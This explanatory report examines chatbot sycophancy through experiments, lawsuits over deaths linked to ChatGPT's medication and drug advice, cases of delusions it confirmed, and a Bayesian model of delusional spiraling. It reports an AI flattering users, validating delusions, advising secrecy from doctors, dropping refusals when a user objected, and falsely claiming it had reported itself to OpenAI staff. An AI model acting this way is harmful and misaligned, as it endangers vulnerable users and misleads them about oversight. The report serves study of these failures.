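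A third set contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, including deception, irresponsibility and self-harm. When the models clearly approved or disapproved of the action, they endorsed it 47% of the time. A typical model gave only about 1,400 such replies, so it clearly endorsed far fewer than half of all the statements.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of live chat with a model the researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or critical. The sycophantic version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

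| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right, after sycophantic replies | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The percentages compare people who received sycophantic replies with people who received critical ones. The effects were smallest in the live chat, the most realistic of the three, where people's belief that they were right rose by about one point on a seven-point scale and their willingness to make amends fell by half a point. The changes were modest, but they followed a single conversation. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had read critical replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared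 with 50% of those who had read sycophantic ones.

Participants were as convinced that they were right after reading replies in a neutral, machine-like tone as after reading warm ones. Those who believed a reply came from an AI trusted it less than those who thought a person had written it, but it swayed them just as much. A company that made its chatbot sound colder in response to complaints about flattery would therefore probably leave the main harm in place.

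Participants rated sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were 13% more likely to want to use it again. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people value seeing themselves as good and honourable, and that a sycophantic reply protects this view without requiring them to change. Many participants did not recognise the flattery and described sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Sycophantic replies mentioned the other person in the dispute less often, so users had less reason to notice that they were hearing only their own side.

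The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people less sure of themselves, rather than flattery making them surer. The researchers measured intentions immediately afterwards, not later behaviour, and for safety they studied quarrels rather than illness. Applying the results to someone who has stopped a medicine is an extrapolation, but a plausible one, since that person also wants to hear that they were right.

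The preference for flattery was much smaller than in the invented example, where user ratings of the two replies differed by 0.6. Suppose instead that users rate the careful reply 0.3 and the agreeable one 0.4. If the primary signal is still 0.4 higher for the careful reply, the agreeable reply wins only when w exceeds 0.8. But if the primary signal is just 0.02 higher for the careful reply, because the message looks harmless, the agreeable reply wins once w exceeds about 0.17. Users' slight preference for agreement can therefore decide the outcome when a developer's other signals barely distinguish the two replies.

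Cheng and colleagues recommend that regulators require tests for sycophancy before a model's release, because they conclude that companies have little commercial reason to fix it themselves. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give some support for that conclusion. They report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said that the company pays attention to whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful to them.

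The April rollback is evidence on the other side, since OpenAI withdrew a model that had done well in trials after enough users complained. But they were complaining about flattery crude enough to notice. María Victoria Carro, a researcher at the University of Buenos Aires, told CNN that sycophancy reduces trust if it is too obvious. Users are much less likely to complain about a reply that agrees with them and seems fair.

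## Medication, drugs and other health decisions that ended in injury or death

The April 2025 screenshots of ChatGPT praising people for stopping medication included no confirmed injuries. But in 2026, two families sued OpenAI over deaths that they say followed ChatGPT's advice on medicines or drugs. One user, Bowen Wan, wanted to think clearly enough to work again, and the other, Sam Nelson, said he wanted to avoid an overdose. Doctors also reported in 2025 that a man had poisoned himself after asking ChatGPT about his diet, though he survived.

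### Bowen Wan's anti-seizure medication

Wan grew up in a small village in China and became a software engineer at Amazon in Seattle. She had severe epilepsy, and the medicine that once controlled it stopped working. Even after trying others, she sometimes had several seizures a day. She went on medical leave in 2021, and her doctors discussed brain surgery. She died in February 2026, aged 31. Colliander (2026) reported in *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI* that her parents, Qun Wan and Meiqin Xu, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 27 October in a California state court in San Francisco.

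A reporter obtained all of the more than 270,000 messages that Wan and ChatGPT exchanged over three years for The New York Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026). *27万条消息与最后的断药计划* (2026), a summary of that investigation on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes how her use of ChatGPT changed. In 2023 she asked about relationships, health insurance and disability benefits. By 2025 she was sending more than 1,500 messages a week. She had come to regard ChatGPT as a friend and was calling her parents less often.

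She worried that her medicines were slowing her thinking and keeping her from returning to software work. She started with her antidepressants, asking ChatGPT to compare drugs and doses and to help her write to her doctor about a change. The doctor, one of the heads of a regional epilepsy centre, agreed to adjust the prescription but thought the dose she proposed was too low to work. There was little wrong with using a chatbot this way, because patients often struggle to put requests to specialists into words, and her doctor could object to the dose he thought was mistaken.

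That check was no longer there when ChatGPT set out a plan to reduce her daily dose of the anti-seizure medicine to zero within weeks. Her parents allege that it encouraged her to keep the plan from her doctors and told her that her worrying symptoms were signs her body was recovering. If so, it made her doctors less likely to recognise the danger and gave her a reason to ignore the symptoms.

After Wan had stopped taking the medicine, she asked whether she should start again and come off it more slowly. According to 凤凰网, ChatGPT told her to stay off it the next day as well. The simplest form of sycophancy, agreeing with the user's latest message, would have led ChatGPT to support the more cautious option Wan had just raised. ChatGPT may instead have been agreeing with what she had wanted for months. It may also have been continuing a plan already in its context, much as a base model continues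 a document. The log alone isn't enough to determine which explanation is right, but researchers could test them by rerunning the conversation with the earlier messages changed.

The King County medical examiner gave the cause of death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, according to the family's law firm, which Colliander cites. Doctors use this term when a person with epilepsy dies suddenly and they find no other cause. Frequent seizures are a major risk factor, and withdrawing medication can cause seizures. But Wan was already having frequent seizures while taking medication, so her risk was high before the taper began. In their complaint, her parents say the medicine was keeping her alive and accuse ChatGPT of effectively practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. The chat log cannot show how much the drug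 was still protecting her, so the first claim will need other evidence.

OpenAI responded that it had retired the model Wan used and that its newer models do better. Wan died more than nine months after the company withdrew its April 2025 update, so the update did not produce the final replies.

### Sam Nelson's questions about drugs

Sam Nelson studied psychology at the University of California, Merced. He started using ChatGPT in 2023 for homework and general questions, and once told his mother that it "had to be right" because it could draw on everything on the internet. He died of an accidental overdose on 31 May 2025, aged 19. His mother, Leila Turner-Scott, and his stepfather, Angus Scott, sued OpenAI and Altman on 12 May 2026. PPC Land (2026) details their 57-page complaint, which reproduces screenshots of his chats up to the morning of his death.

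His first known question about drugs dates from 19 November 2023, according to SFGATE's *A Calif. teen trusted ChatGPT for drug advice* (2026). He asked how much of a herbal drug would produce a strong high. Futurism's *Trip Sitter* quotes the reason he gave: "I want to make sure so I don't overdose." ChatGPT refused to answer. A screenshot dated 9 April 2024 shows it refusing again. By then he was regularly asking whether he would be all right if he combined various substances.

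The plaintiffs attribute what happened next to a change of model. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, and they allege that Altman cut months of planned safety testing to about a week so that it would launch a day before a Google announcement. They also allege that OpenAI now instructed ChatGPT, in its Model Spec, to "inform - not influence" on subjects including drug use, and not to seem preachy or try to change anyone's mind. By December 2024 ChatGPT was giving Nelson formatted lists of the pros and cons of using one drug to come down from another. In May 2025, according to the complaint, it advised him how to get a stronger effect from a cough medicine.

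New rules could explain why ChatGPT began to answer, but they do not explain the worst replies well. Telling someone which drug to take next influences him, so those replies went against the instruction that the plaintiffs quote. The change between the two models may also have been less sharp than the complaint suggests. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1370* summarises an allegation by Nelson's mother that, over about 18 months, ChatGPT sometimes gave detailed instructions after first refusing. The complaint alleges that the model quickly reversed its position when Nelson showed even mild displeasure. This is sycophancy, and it would make a refusal little protection for any user who objected to it.

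ChatGPT also had information that should have made it more careful. In June 2024, its memory feature recorded that Nelson had a serious problem with several drugs, and later that month that he was interested in using them. ChatGPT could draw on these records in later chats, whereas Sewell Setzer's disclosures were scattered across separate ones. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT used the saved information to personalise drug advice instead of referring Nelson to treatment. ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son's drug-induced death* quotes them as saying ChatGPT became "a validator" of harmful behaviour.

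In their last conversation, ChatGPT recognised that Nelson had taken too much of one drug and told him that mixing certain sedatives is "how people stop breathing". When he felt sick later in the chat, it recommended a sedative as one of his "best moves right now". Gizmodo reports that it also said the sedative could "smooth out" his high. He then described blurred vision and hiccups, which the complaint says can be signs of shallow breathing. ChatGPT did not tell him to get medical help, and offered to "troubleshoot further" if the nausea continued.

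The complaint blames some of the failures on a compressed context window, which let the model read only a limited stretch of earlier conversation and left out its own warnings. That could have mattered over 18 months of chats, but it is a less likely explanation for the last day, when the model gave the warning and the recommendation in the same conversation. It seems more likely that the model treated the nausea as a new problem and tried to help with it, without taking into account the danger it had already described.

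Approval-seeking may not be the main reason ChatGPT missed the emergency, either. The complaint cites a study in which clinicians wrote 60 medical scenarios and researchers used them to generate 960 chatbot responses. OpenAI's system missed more than half of the high-risk emergencies, including respiratory failure. No user in these scenarios had spent months steering it away from a hospital, so poor medical judgement can produce the same omission. Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care* describes another lawsuit, in which lawyers for Scott Winters, a former pastor who survived, allege that GPT-4o drew on his faith to coach him away from hospital while he was developing blood clots in both lungs.

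Nelson's toxicology report found alcohol as well as other drugs. DoubleBlind's *ChatGPT’s Drug Advice Under Scrutiny After Teen’s Overdose* points out that ChatGPT had warned him about alcohol and that he had not followed the warning. He may also have taken a stronger form of the herbal drug than the one usually sold. The plaintiffs therefore overstate their case when they claim, as quoted in Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*, that he died after following the "exact medical advice" of GPT-4o. One of their lawyers also goes too far in Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death* by saying that ChatGPT did not give even the most basic warning that the mixture could kill, since the complaint quotes a closely related warning from the same chat. These objections do not answer the narrower allegation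 that ChatGPT recommended another sedative despite having information that he had already taken too much, and did not tell him to get help when he got worse.

OpenAI called Nelson's death heartbreaking in a statement to CBS News, reported in *Their son died of a drug overdose after consulting ChatGPT*. The company said that Nelson had used a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available, that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical or mental health care, and that its current safeguards are designed to identify distress, handle harmful requests safely and guide people to real-world help.

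### A man who replaced his table salt

Both lawsuits rest on long chat histories, but doctors at the University of Washington had no chat history when they reported a case of bromide poisoning in 2025. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was increasingly paranoid and hallucinating. The doctors placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold after he tried to leave.

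When the man had recovered enough to explain himself, he said he had read about the dangers of table salt (sodium chloride) and had decided to remove chloride from his diet as an experiment. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. Bromide builds up in the body and disturbs the nervous system. It was once a common ingredient in sedatives, and bromide poisoning was a familiar cause of psychiatric admissions in the early twentieth century. The man spent three weeks in hospital and recovered.

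The doctors never saw his conversation with ChatGPT, so they did not know what he had asked or what it had answered. They inferred from the dates that he had probably used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. When they asked GPT-3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning. The chatbot also did not ask why they wanted to know, as they presumed a medical professional would have. Chatbots' answers vary and the man's wording is unknown, so this test shows only that such an answer was possible.

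Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, and the man may have applied a correct statement about chemistry to his food. If so, ChatGPT did not flatter him, and it had no obviously dangerous request to refuse. It needed to ask what the substitute was for. Under OpenAI's terms of use, people should not treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice. That is reasonable, but someone who thinks he is asking about chemistry has little reason to think it applies to him.

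### Models that know better and comply anyway

ChatGPT described a danger to Nelson and then, on the family's account, recommended something that increased it. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) studied a simpler form of this inconsistency in *When helpfulness backfires*, published in *npj Digital Medicine*. They first checked that the models could match two names for the same medicine, such as Tylenol and acetaminophen, and then made requests that the models should have rejected on that basis. In one, the user says that Tylenol has been found to have new side effects and asks for a note telling people to take acetaminophen instead. The note would be false because the two are the same drug.

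The researchers tried this with 50 drugs on five models. All three OpenAI models, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, wrote the misleading note every time. The smaller of two Llama models from Meta did so in 94% of cases. The larger one refused most often but still complied with many requests.

Two simple changes to the prompt helped a great deal. One told the model it was allowed to refuse, and the other reminded it to recall the relevant facts before answering. With both changes, GPT-4 and GPT-4o rejected the request and gave the correct reason in 94% of cases. The smaller Llama model also refused more often, but sometimes without identifying what was wrong, which prevented the false note but did not correct the user's mistake.

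Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned two of the smaller models on several hundred illogical requests. The models then rejected 99 to 100% of illogical requests that they had not seen in training, and did almost as well as before on tests of general and medical knowledge. But in a small separate check, they turned down some sensible requests.

These were 2024 models answering single messages, and they had the knowledge to recognize the false premise. The results show that they complied anyway, in large part because they treated the instruction as something to carry out. The results are less relevant to Wan's case. Her request to come off a medicine contained no contradiction, and the danger lay in her medical history and the speed of the plan, which a list of equivalent drug names would not have revealed. Permission to refuse would help with such a request only if the model could also judge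 when to refuse.

### When refusing is also dangerous

That judgement is difficult because Wan had a right to stop her treatment. In most legal systems, adults who can understand and weigh a medical decision may decline treatment even when their doctors think it unwise or life-threatening. Neurologists also taper patients off anti-seizure drugs when switching them to another drug, and sometimes after years without a seizure. Stopping suddenly is usually more dangerous than tapering, so a chatbot that refused to discuss the subject at all could leave a determined person to stop suddenly and without help.

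Anthropic's constitution for Claude says that when a legal activity endangers only the user, the model should weigh the person's welfare against their autonomy and generally err towards autonomy. Stopping a prescribed medicine usually fits that description. There is a serious case for this principle, because adults routinely make risky choices about diet, sport and alcohol, and they would soon stop listening to a chatbot that lectured them.

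But a doctor who respects a patient's refusal of treatment still explains the risk, checks that the patient has understood it and stays in contact. A patient who believes that her warning signs are evidence of recovery does not understand the decision she is making, and if her only adviser recommends secrecy, she has no way to find out that she is wrong. If the allegations by Wan's parents are accurate, ChatGPT's replies undermined her autonomy as well as her safety.

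People can reasonably disagree about what a chatbot should do when someone understands the risk, has asked a doctor for help and has been turned down. Supporters of harm reduction, the approach behind needle exchanges and drug-checking services, would say that this person will go ahead regardless and is safer with accurate information. That argument supports explaining in general terms why gradual changes are safer. It is weaker for a personal schedule, which depends on the patient's seizures, other medicines and response to each step. A chatbot can't examine any of these, and the schedule's precision may persuade someone to start who would otherwise have waited. For someone with severe epilepsy, the first clear sign that a taper is too fast may be a fatal seizure, so the case against a schedule is much stronger than for most medicines.

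Nelson's family have asked the courts for an order that would make ChatGPT refuse all questions about illicit drug use and end conversations automatically during a medical crisis. The order would also suspend ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, until independent experts certify it as safe. A fixed refusal, if it had held, would have prevented the recommendation on the last day, but it would also have removed the warnings about breathing and alcohol. Rhana Hashemi, a Stanford researcher on adolescent substance use, told DoubleBlind that the case reflects young people's "real desire for information to stay safe". Nelson gave that reason with his first question. ChatGPT refused to answer it, but he remained interested in drugs and kept asking ChatGPT about them.

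Ending the conversation during a crisis is the weakest of these proposals, because a person who is having trouble breathing may have nobody else to talk to. The chatbot should instead stop giving any advice about drugs and repeat, in short sentences, that the person should call emergency services and wake someone nearby. That was the only useful reply when Nelson described his symptoms. Earlier, a good reply could have explained that combining sedatives is dangerous because it can slow breathing, declined to suggest any dose or additional drug, and offered help finding a poison centre or addiction service. The chatbot would also have had to give the same answer after he objected.

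A good reply to Wan's first request would have acknowledged that slowed thinking is a known side effect of several anti-seizure medicines and a sound reason to ask for a change. It would have told her plainly that reducing the medicine without supervision could cause seizures and kill her, and asked whether she had already changed anything. It could then have helped her write to her doctor, as ChatGPT had done with the antidepressant, to explain how the side effects affected her and ask what alternatives remained. If she did not trust that doctor, it could have helped her find a second neurologist.

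Simply telling her to start again would not have been a safe answer to her last question, because restarting some anti-seizure medicines at full strength after a gap can cause a severe reaction. For the same reason, a chatbot could not safely have told her how much to take. It could have told her to phone the epilepsy centre at once, or emergency services if she had a seizure first, and not to be alone in the meantime. It could also have used the details in the conversation to list exactly what she had stopped taking and when, so that she had them ready for the call.

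## Conversations that confirmed delusions

Wan asked ChatGPT how to stop taking a medicine, but other users asked it whether something they had come to believe was true, and some asked whether they were losing their minds. Psychiatrists group delusions by theme. People with a grandiose delusion believe they have extraordinary powers or have made a momentous discovery. Those with a persecutory delusion believe others are spying on them or plotting against them, and those with a religious delusion believe God has chosen them for a special role. Lawsuits against OpenAI describe long conversations with GPT-4o in 2025 involving each of these three kinds of delusion.

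### Allan Brooks's mathematical discovery

Allan Brooks ran a recruiting business in Ontario, Canada, and had no history of mental illness. He had used ChatGPT since 2023 for emails, recipes and occasional complaints about life. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) quotes dated messages at length, so readers can follow his lawyers' version of the conversation almost turn by turn.

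The conversation began in May 2025, when Brooks asked ChatGPT for a simple explanation of pi and got a textbook answer. He then said that current mathematics seemed like "a 2D approach to a 4D world", which ChatGPT called "incredibly insightful". Soon he had a theory that numbers emerge over time rather than being fixed, and ChatGPT had named it "chronoarithmics". When he asked whether it solved many mathematical mysteries, ChatGPT answered that it might offer "an entirely new layer of math" if they were right "in even a partial sense". Though heavily hedged, this answer encouraged Brooks to continue.

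He asked ChatGPT for an honest opinion and asked whether he sounded delusional. It replied that he was "not even remotely crazy" and that his questions stretched the edges of human understanding. Even a correct answer about his sanity would not have tested the theory, because a sane person can be wrong about numbers.

ChatGPT had told Brooks that the theory could break the encryption that protects global payments. Just before three in the morning on 13 May, he asked whether the chatbot was stuck in a role-playing loop that existed only inside their conversation. His suspicion was close to the truth, but ChatGPT denied it. As proof, it said that he had cracked 1024-bit keys and that his code would work just as well outside the chat. This proof was unreliable because ChatGPT, the source he was trying to check, had also told him that the simulations worked.

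On 19 May he wrote that his brother thought he was crazy and in some sort of mania. ChatGPT listed reasons to think he was not delusional. It wrote that he did not claim to be a god or a messiah, and that he had asked for peer review and expert opinion. It also told him that he did not need his brother to believe him.

By then Brooks was spending more than ten hours a day on ChatGPT and forgetting to eat. With its help he wrote to the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and other bodies to warn them about the danger to encryption. When they did not answer, ChatGPT told him that surveillance by at least one national security agency was "now probable". Brooks now had a persecutory belief as well as a grandiose one, and the lack of replies seemed to confirm both, though it was the most likely response to such an email from a stranger.

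The complaint alleges that he asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times in about four weeks, and that it reassured him every time. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues, clinicians who summarised the case for a psychiatry podcast, give the same count and quote one request: "You're not just hyping me up, right".

Brooks finally described the discoveries to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that they were real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". Gemini read a fresh summary, whereas ChatGPT had weeks of its own enthusiastic replies in context. A new ChatGPT conversation might also have produced a sceptical answer, so the exchange does not establish that Gemini was the more honest model. For a user in Brooks's position, a second opinion is more useful when it comes from outside the conversation.

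When Brooks confronted ChatGPT, it first defended the story and then conceded that it had reinforced a narrative and let it become "a feedback loop". He asked it to report itself to OpenAI, and it falsely told him that it had submitted several critical flags and that staff would review the conversation as a serious incident. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who studied the full transcript, knew that ChatGPT could not report itself when he worked there, but he found its claims so convincing that he asked the company, which confirmed that ChatGPT still could not (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*).

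The simpler explanation for ChatGPT's confession is that it was still agreeing with Brooks, although the complaint treats the confession as a sign that OpenAI knew what was happening to him. ChatGPT had told him the discovery was real while he believed in it, then agreed when he came to believe that it had deceived him and ought to report itself. Its false claims to have done so may have caused further harm, since a distressed user who thinks staff are already reviewing his case has less reason to look for help elsewhere.

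Brooks also emailed OpenAI's support team. According to the complaint, a person eventually acknowledged "a critical failure in the safeguards", but Adler found that most of the replies were generic or irrelevant, including advice on personalisation settings. An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT. The company said it had since used advice from mental health experts to improve responses to people in distress, and that it now directs users to professional help and encourages breaks.

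The complaint is careless in places, for example crediting OpenAI with Cheng and colleagues' finding that flattery makes people less willing to repair a quarrel. But the chat excerpts are dated and timed, and Adler's reading of the whole transcript supports the main story. The dates also place Brooks's questions about pi after OpenAI withdrew the April update to GPT-4o, which fits reporting that the restored version was already too flattering.

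### Stein-Erik Soelberg and the printer

Unlike Brooks, who was well when he started, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, had been struggling for years. *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Connecticut*, a statement by Hagens Berman, the law firm that represents his estate, dates the decline in his mental health to 2018. He divorced, moved in with his mother, Suzanne Adams, and showed signs of unsafe drinking. On 5 August 2025, Soelberg, 56, killed Adams, 83, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut. Her estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft that December. His estate sued OpenAI separately, and a federal judge declined to dismiss that suit in April 2026, according to Hagens Berman.

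Soelberg had posted several hours of video on YouTube in which he scrolled through his chats. *ChatGPT and AI accused of role in murder in first-of-its-kind suit* (Hawkinson, 2025) quotes one exchange from the complaint by Adams's estate, in which he reported that a printer in his mother's home office blinked when he walked past. The estate alleges that ChatGPT offered no ordinary explanation for the blinking and told him that the machine was "not just a printer" but a device for detecting motion and relaying surveillance.

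ChatGPT then said that his mother was either knowingly protecting the device or acting under "internal programming or conditioning". Both explanations made her part of the plot, and ChatGPT did not mention the obvious alternative, that the device was an ordinary printer. By her estate's account, ChatGPT did more than agree with Soelberg, because he mentioned a blinking light and ChatGPT supplied the device's functions and his mother's role. Soelberg's own estate similarly alleges that ChatGPT first confirmed his suspicions and soon began suggesting new ones.

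At another point he sent ChatGPT a glitch in a news broadcast and compared himself to Neo, who discovers in *The Matrix* that the visible world is a simulation. ChatGPT replied that the glitch confirmed his "awakening". According to his estate's complaint, quoted in 860 AM The Answer's *Murderer's estate blames talks with ChatGPT for his crime*, ChatGPT also told him that he was not crazy and that "your vigilance here is fully justified".

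Soelberg also sought a reality check by asking ChatGPT for a clinical evaluation. Hagens Berman reports that ChatGPT wrote something resembling a medical report, which gave him a "Delusion Risk Score" of "Near zero". The report ended by endorsing his delusion: "He believes he is being watched. He is." A psychiatrist would not have relied on the patient's word alone, but ChatGPT had only his word and its own earlier replies, so it could not have evaluated him even if it had tried to be impartial. It should have told him so and referred him to a doctor.

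*OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over 'paranoid delusions'* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) notes that the available chats contain no discussion of Soelberg killing his mother or himself, and that, according to the suit, OpenAI has declined to give her estate the full history. Soelberg probably chose to post replies that supported him. His videos are therefore good evidence that ChatGPT wrote the replies they show, but weak evidence for the estate's claim that it never suggested he see a mental health professional. The missing chats could weaken the case against OpenAI or make it much stronger.

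OpenAI called the deaths "incredibly heartbreaking" and did not address the merits of the allegations. It told Collins and colleagues it was reviewing the filings and continuing to train ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm conversations and guide people towards real-world support. It also said it had begun routing sensitive conversations to safer models.

### Christian Faith Madison's prophecies

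Christian Faith Madison, a 29-year-old accountant in Alabama with a young son, started using ChatGPT in December 2024 for emails and expenses. She died by suicide on 9 June 2025. A suit on her son's behalf, filed in California in June 2026, became public the following month. According to AL.com's *ChatGPT convinced an Alabama woman to end her life* (2026), the family's lawyers allege that ChatGPT became her friend, then her love and finally her God, and that it persuaded her she was a prophet destined to heal humanity by transforming religion.

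In much of the conversation, Madison wrote down her prophecies, and ChatGPT interpreted them and compiled them into religious texts. The lawyers say its interpretations kept returning to death, pain and sacrifice, and that it eventually convinced her that she had to die to fulfil her destiny and would return in a purified form. If so, what looked like help with a manuscript strengthened her delusion, because each new text gave her a more complete version of what she already half believed.

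The headline of Dupré's (2026) report for Futurism quotes ChatGPT telling Madison, "You Are Not Delusional... You Are Prophetic". The denial implies that someone had raised the possibility of delusion, whether Madison, a person she had mentioned or ChatGPT itself. ChatGPT similarly told Brooks that he was not delusional and was making a discovery. In both cases, it offered a flattering explanation for the experiences that had prompted the worry.

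Dupré's article also quotes a line, apparently from ChatGPT, that denies Madison's death would be suicide and calls it surrender. If the attribution is right, the model recognised that the subject was suicide but still put the religious story first. When Sewell Setzer used the word "suicide", his companion character had at least tried to dissuade him.

These are allegations from one side. OpenAI did not reply to Dupré's request for comment, and AL.com could not reach the company. OECD's *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Contributed to Alabama Woman's Suicide* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, states that ChatGPT "directly led" to the harm. But the entry is based on a news article about the lawsuit, and its summary is labeled AI-generated, so it adds no independent evidence about the cause.

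Another religious case suggests that telling a chatbot about an illness does not protect the user enough. Michael Lines, who survived a near-fatal crisis, had told ChatGPT he had bipolar disorder, according to Tech Justice Law Project, which represents him. His lawyers allege that ChatGPT still sometimes affirmed his suspicion that he was a messianic figure. Grandiose religious ideas are a well-known symptom of mania, so the diagnosis should have changed how the model interpreted everything he wrote afterward.

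### Eugene Torres and ketamine

Eugene Torres, an accountant, also had no history of mental illness when he began using ChatGPT for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe and could escape only by unplugging his mind from it. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family, according to Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*.

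His case involves both kinds of harm, which the lawsuits mostly describe separately. Ketamine, an anaesthetic, can make people feel detached from their bodies and surroundings, which may seem like confirmation to someone who already suspects that the world is unreal. The family members he cut off were also the people most likely to notice a change in him.

*Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes what is evidently the same man. He asked ChatGPT whether complete belief would let him survive an act that would have killed him, and it told him he would not be harmed. His delusion lifted after he asked follow-up questions. The article also mentions a woman's complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission that ChatGPT had told her son to stop taking his medication and stop listening to his parents, before what she called a "delusional breakdown".

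### Why agreement rarely triggers a refusal

Torres's question about surviving came close to overt harm, but most of the other messages did not. A refusal withholds something, such as instructions, a document or an image, and a user who describes a theory of numbers or a blinking printer has requested nothing forbidden. The model can still do harm by replying "yes". To avoid that, it has to disagree with the user, which is a different skill from refusing, and seeking approval makes disagreeing harder.

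Brooks's lawyers point out that ChatGPT refuses to reproduce a copyrighted book, and argue that OpenAI could have stopped a delusional conversation just as automatically. The comparison is fair as a complaint about priorities, but a delusion is harder to recognize than an explicit request for a whole book. Someone who says that numbers emerge over time could be a novelist, a philosopher, a student who has misunderstood a lecture or a man in a mental health crisis. A model that treated every report of a divine calling as a sign of illness would also insult many religious people.

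Alex Taylor's conversation illustrates how the threshold can work in practice. Taylor, who had bipolar and schizoaffective disorders, came to believe in April 2025 that OpenAI had killed a conscious being inside ChatGPT. This delusion was already well developed when he told the chatbot that he planned to "spill blood". Nolan recounts from earlier reporting that its first replies appeared to encourage him, and that its safety filters activated only after that and urged him to seek help. The police shot him dead the same day. OpenAI said at the time that it was working to reduce the ways ChatGPT might unintentionally reinforce existing negative behaviour.

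Adler ran OpenAI's own classifiers over one of Brooks's conversations, which contained more than 200 messages from ChatGPT. They flagged 83% of those messages for over-validation, 86% for unwavering agreement and 91% for affirming that the user was unique. The rates varied between conversations, and without the rates for ordinary chats, readers can't judge how abnormal these are. Adler concluded that the warning signal existed but was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop", so nothing acted on it.

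Brooks's messages contained simpler warning signs. A model may be unable to tell whether a mathematical idea has merit, but it can still recognise when a person asks whether he is delusional, reports that his brother suspects mania and writes at three in the morning. In a useful reply, the chatbot would have said that it could not settle the question from inside the conversation, and suggested that he sleep, then talk to his brother, then consult a mathematician.

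Adams's estate alleges that OpenAI instructed GPT-4o not to challenge false premises. If the estate can prove this, OpenAI's policy was part of the reason GPT-4o agreed with delusions, and training on users' preferences does not fully explain it.

### How agreement becomes conviction

Stanford HAI's *AI's delusional spirals and what to do about them* describes the usual pattern, in which a user presents a grandiose, paranoid or imaginary idea and the model affirms it, then keeps reassuring the user without the resistance that a friend or therapist would offer. This explains how a user might hold on to an idea, but it is less clear why a sceptical person who keeps asking for confirmation would grow more certain.

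Bayes' rule is a formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is simplest in odds, the probability that an idea is true divided by the probability that it is false. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the idea is true divided by its probability if the idea is false.

Suppose a user gives an idea a 10% chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 9. If the user assumes that a chatbot is twice as likely to agree with a true idea as with a false one, the odds double each time it agrees.

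| Agreeing messages | Odds | Belief that the idea is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| 2 | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| 3 | 8 to 9 | 47% |
| 4 | 16 to 9 | 64% |
| 5 | 32 to 9 | 78% |

The last figure is 32 divided by 41. The user's arithmetic is correct, but the assumption about the chatbot is wrong. If the chatbot would agree whether or not the idea was true, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the belief should stay at 10% however many times it agrees. If it agrees with every true idea and 90% of false ones, the ratio is about 1.11, and five messages should raise the belief only to 16%. Even an honest adviser's answers should count for less each time the user repeats the question, because the answers are not independent.

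Brooks asked the chatbot more than 50 times. Asking again feels like caution to someone who treats each answer as new evidence, but it adds to the error.

### The model of Chandra and colleagues

In the invented example, the chatbot always agrees and the user never wavers. Chandra and colleagues built a fuller model in which the user's opinion can move either way on a single factual question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. Each round has four steps.

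1. The user states an opinion, choosing it at random in proportion to her current belief. If she thinks there is a 70% chance that vaccines are dangerous, she argues for danger in 70% of rounds.
2. The chatbot privately receives some pieces of evidence about the fact, which resemble the day's headlines.
3. It picks one piece to mention. With probability π it is sycophantic and makes whatever claim will most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it reports a randomly chosen piece truthfully.
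4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is always impartial.

Any lasting false belief comes from the loop in which her opinion determines the chatbot's message and the message changes her next opinion. The chatbot has no goal of persuading her of either answer, and it lacks the information to determine which one is true.

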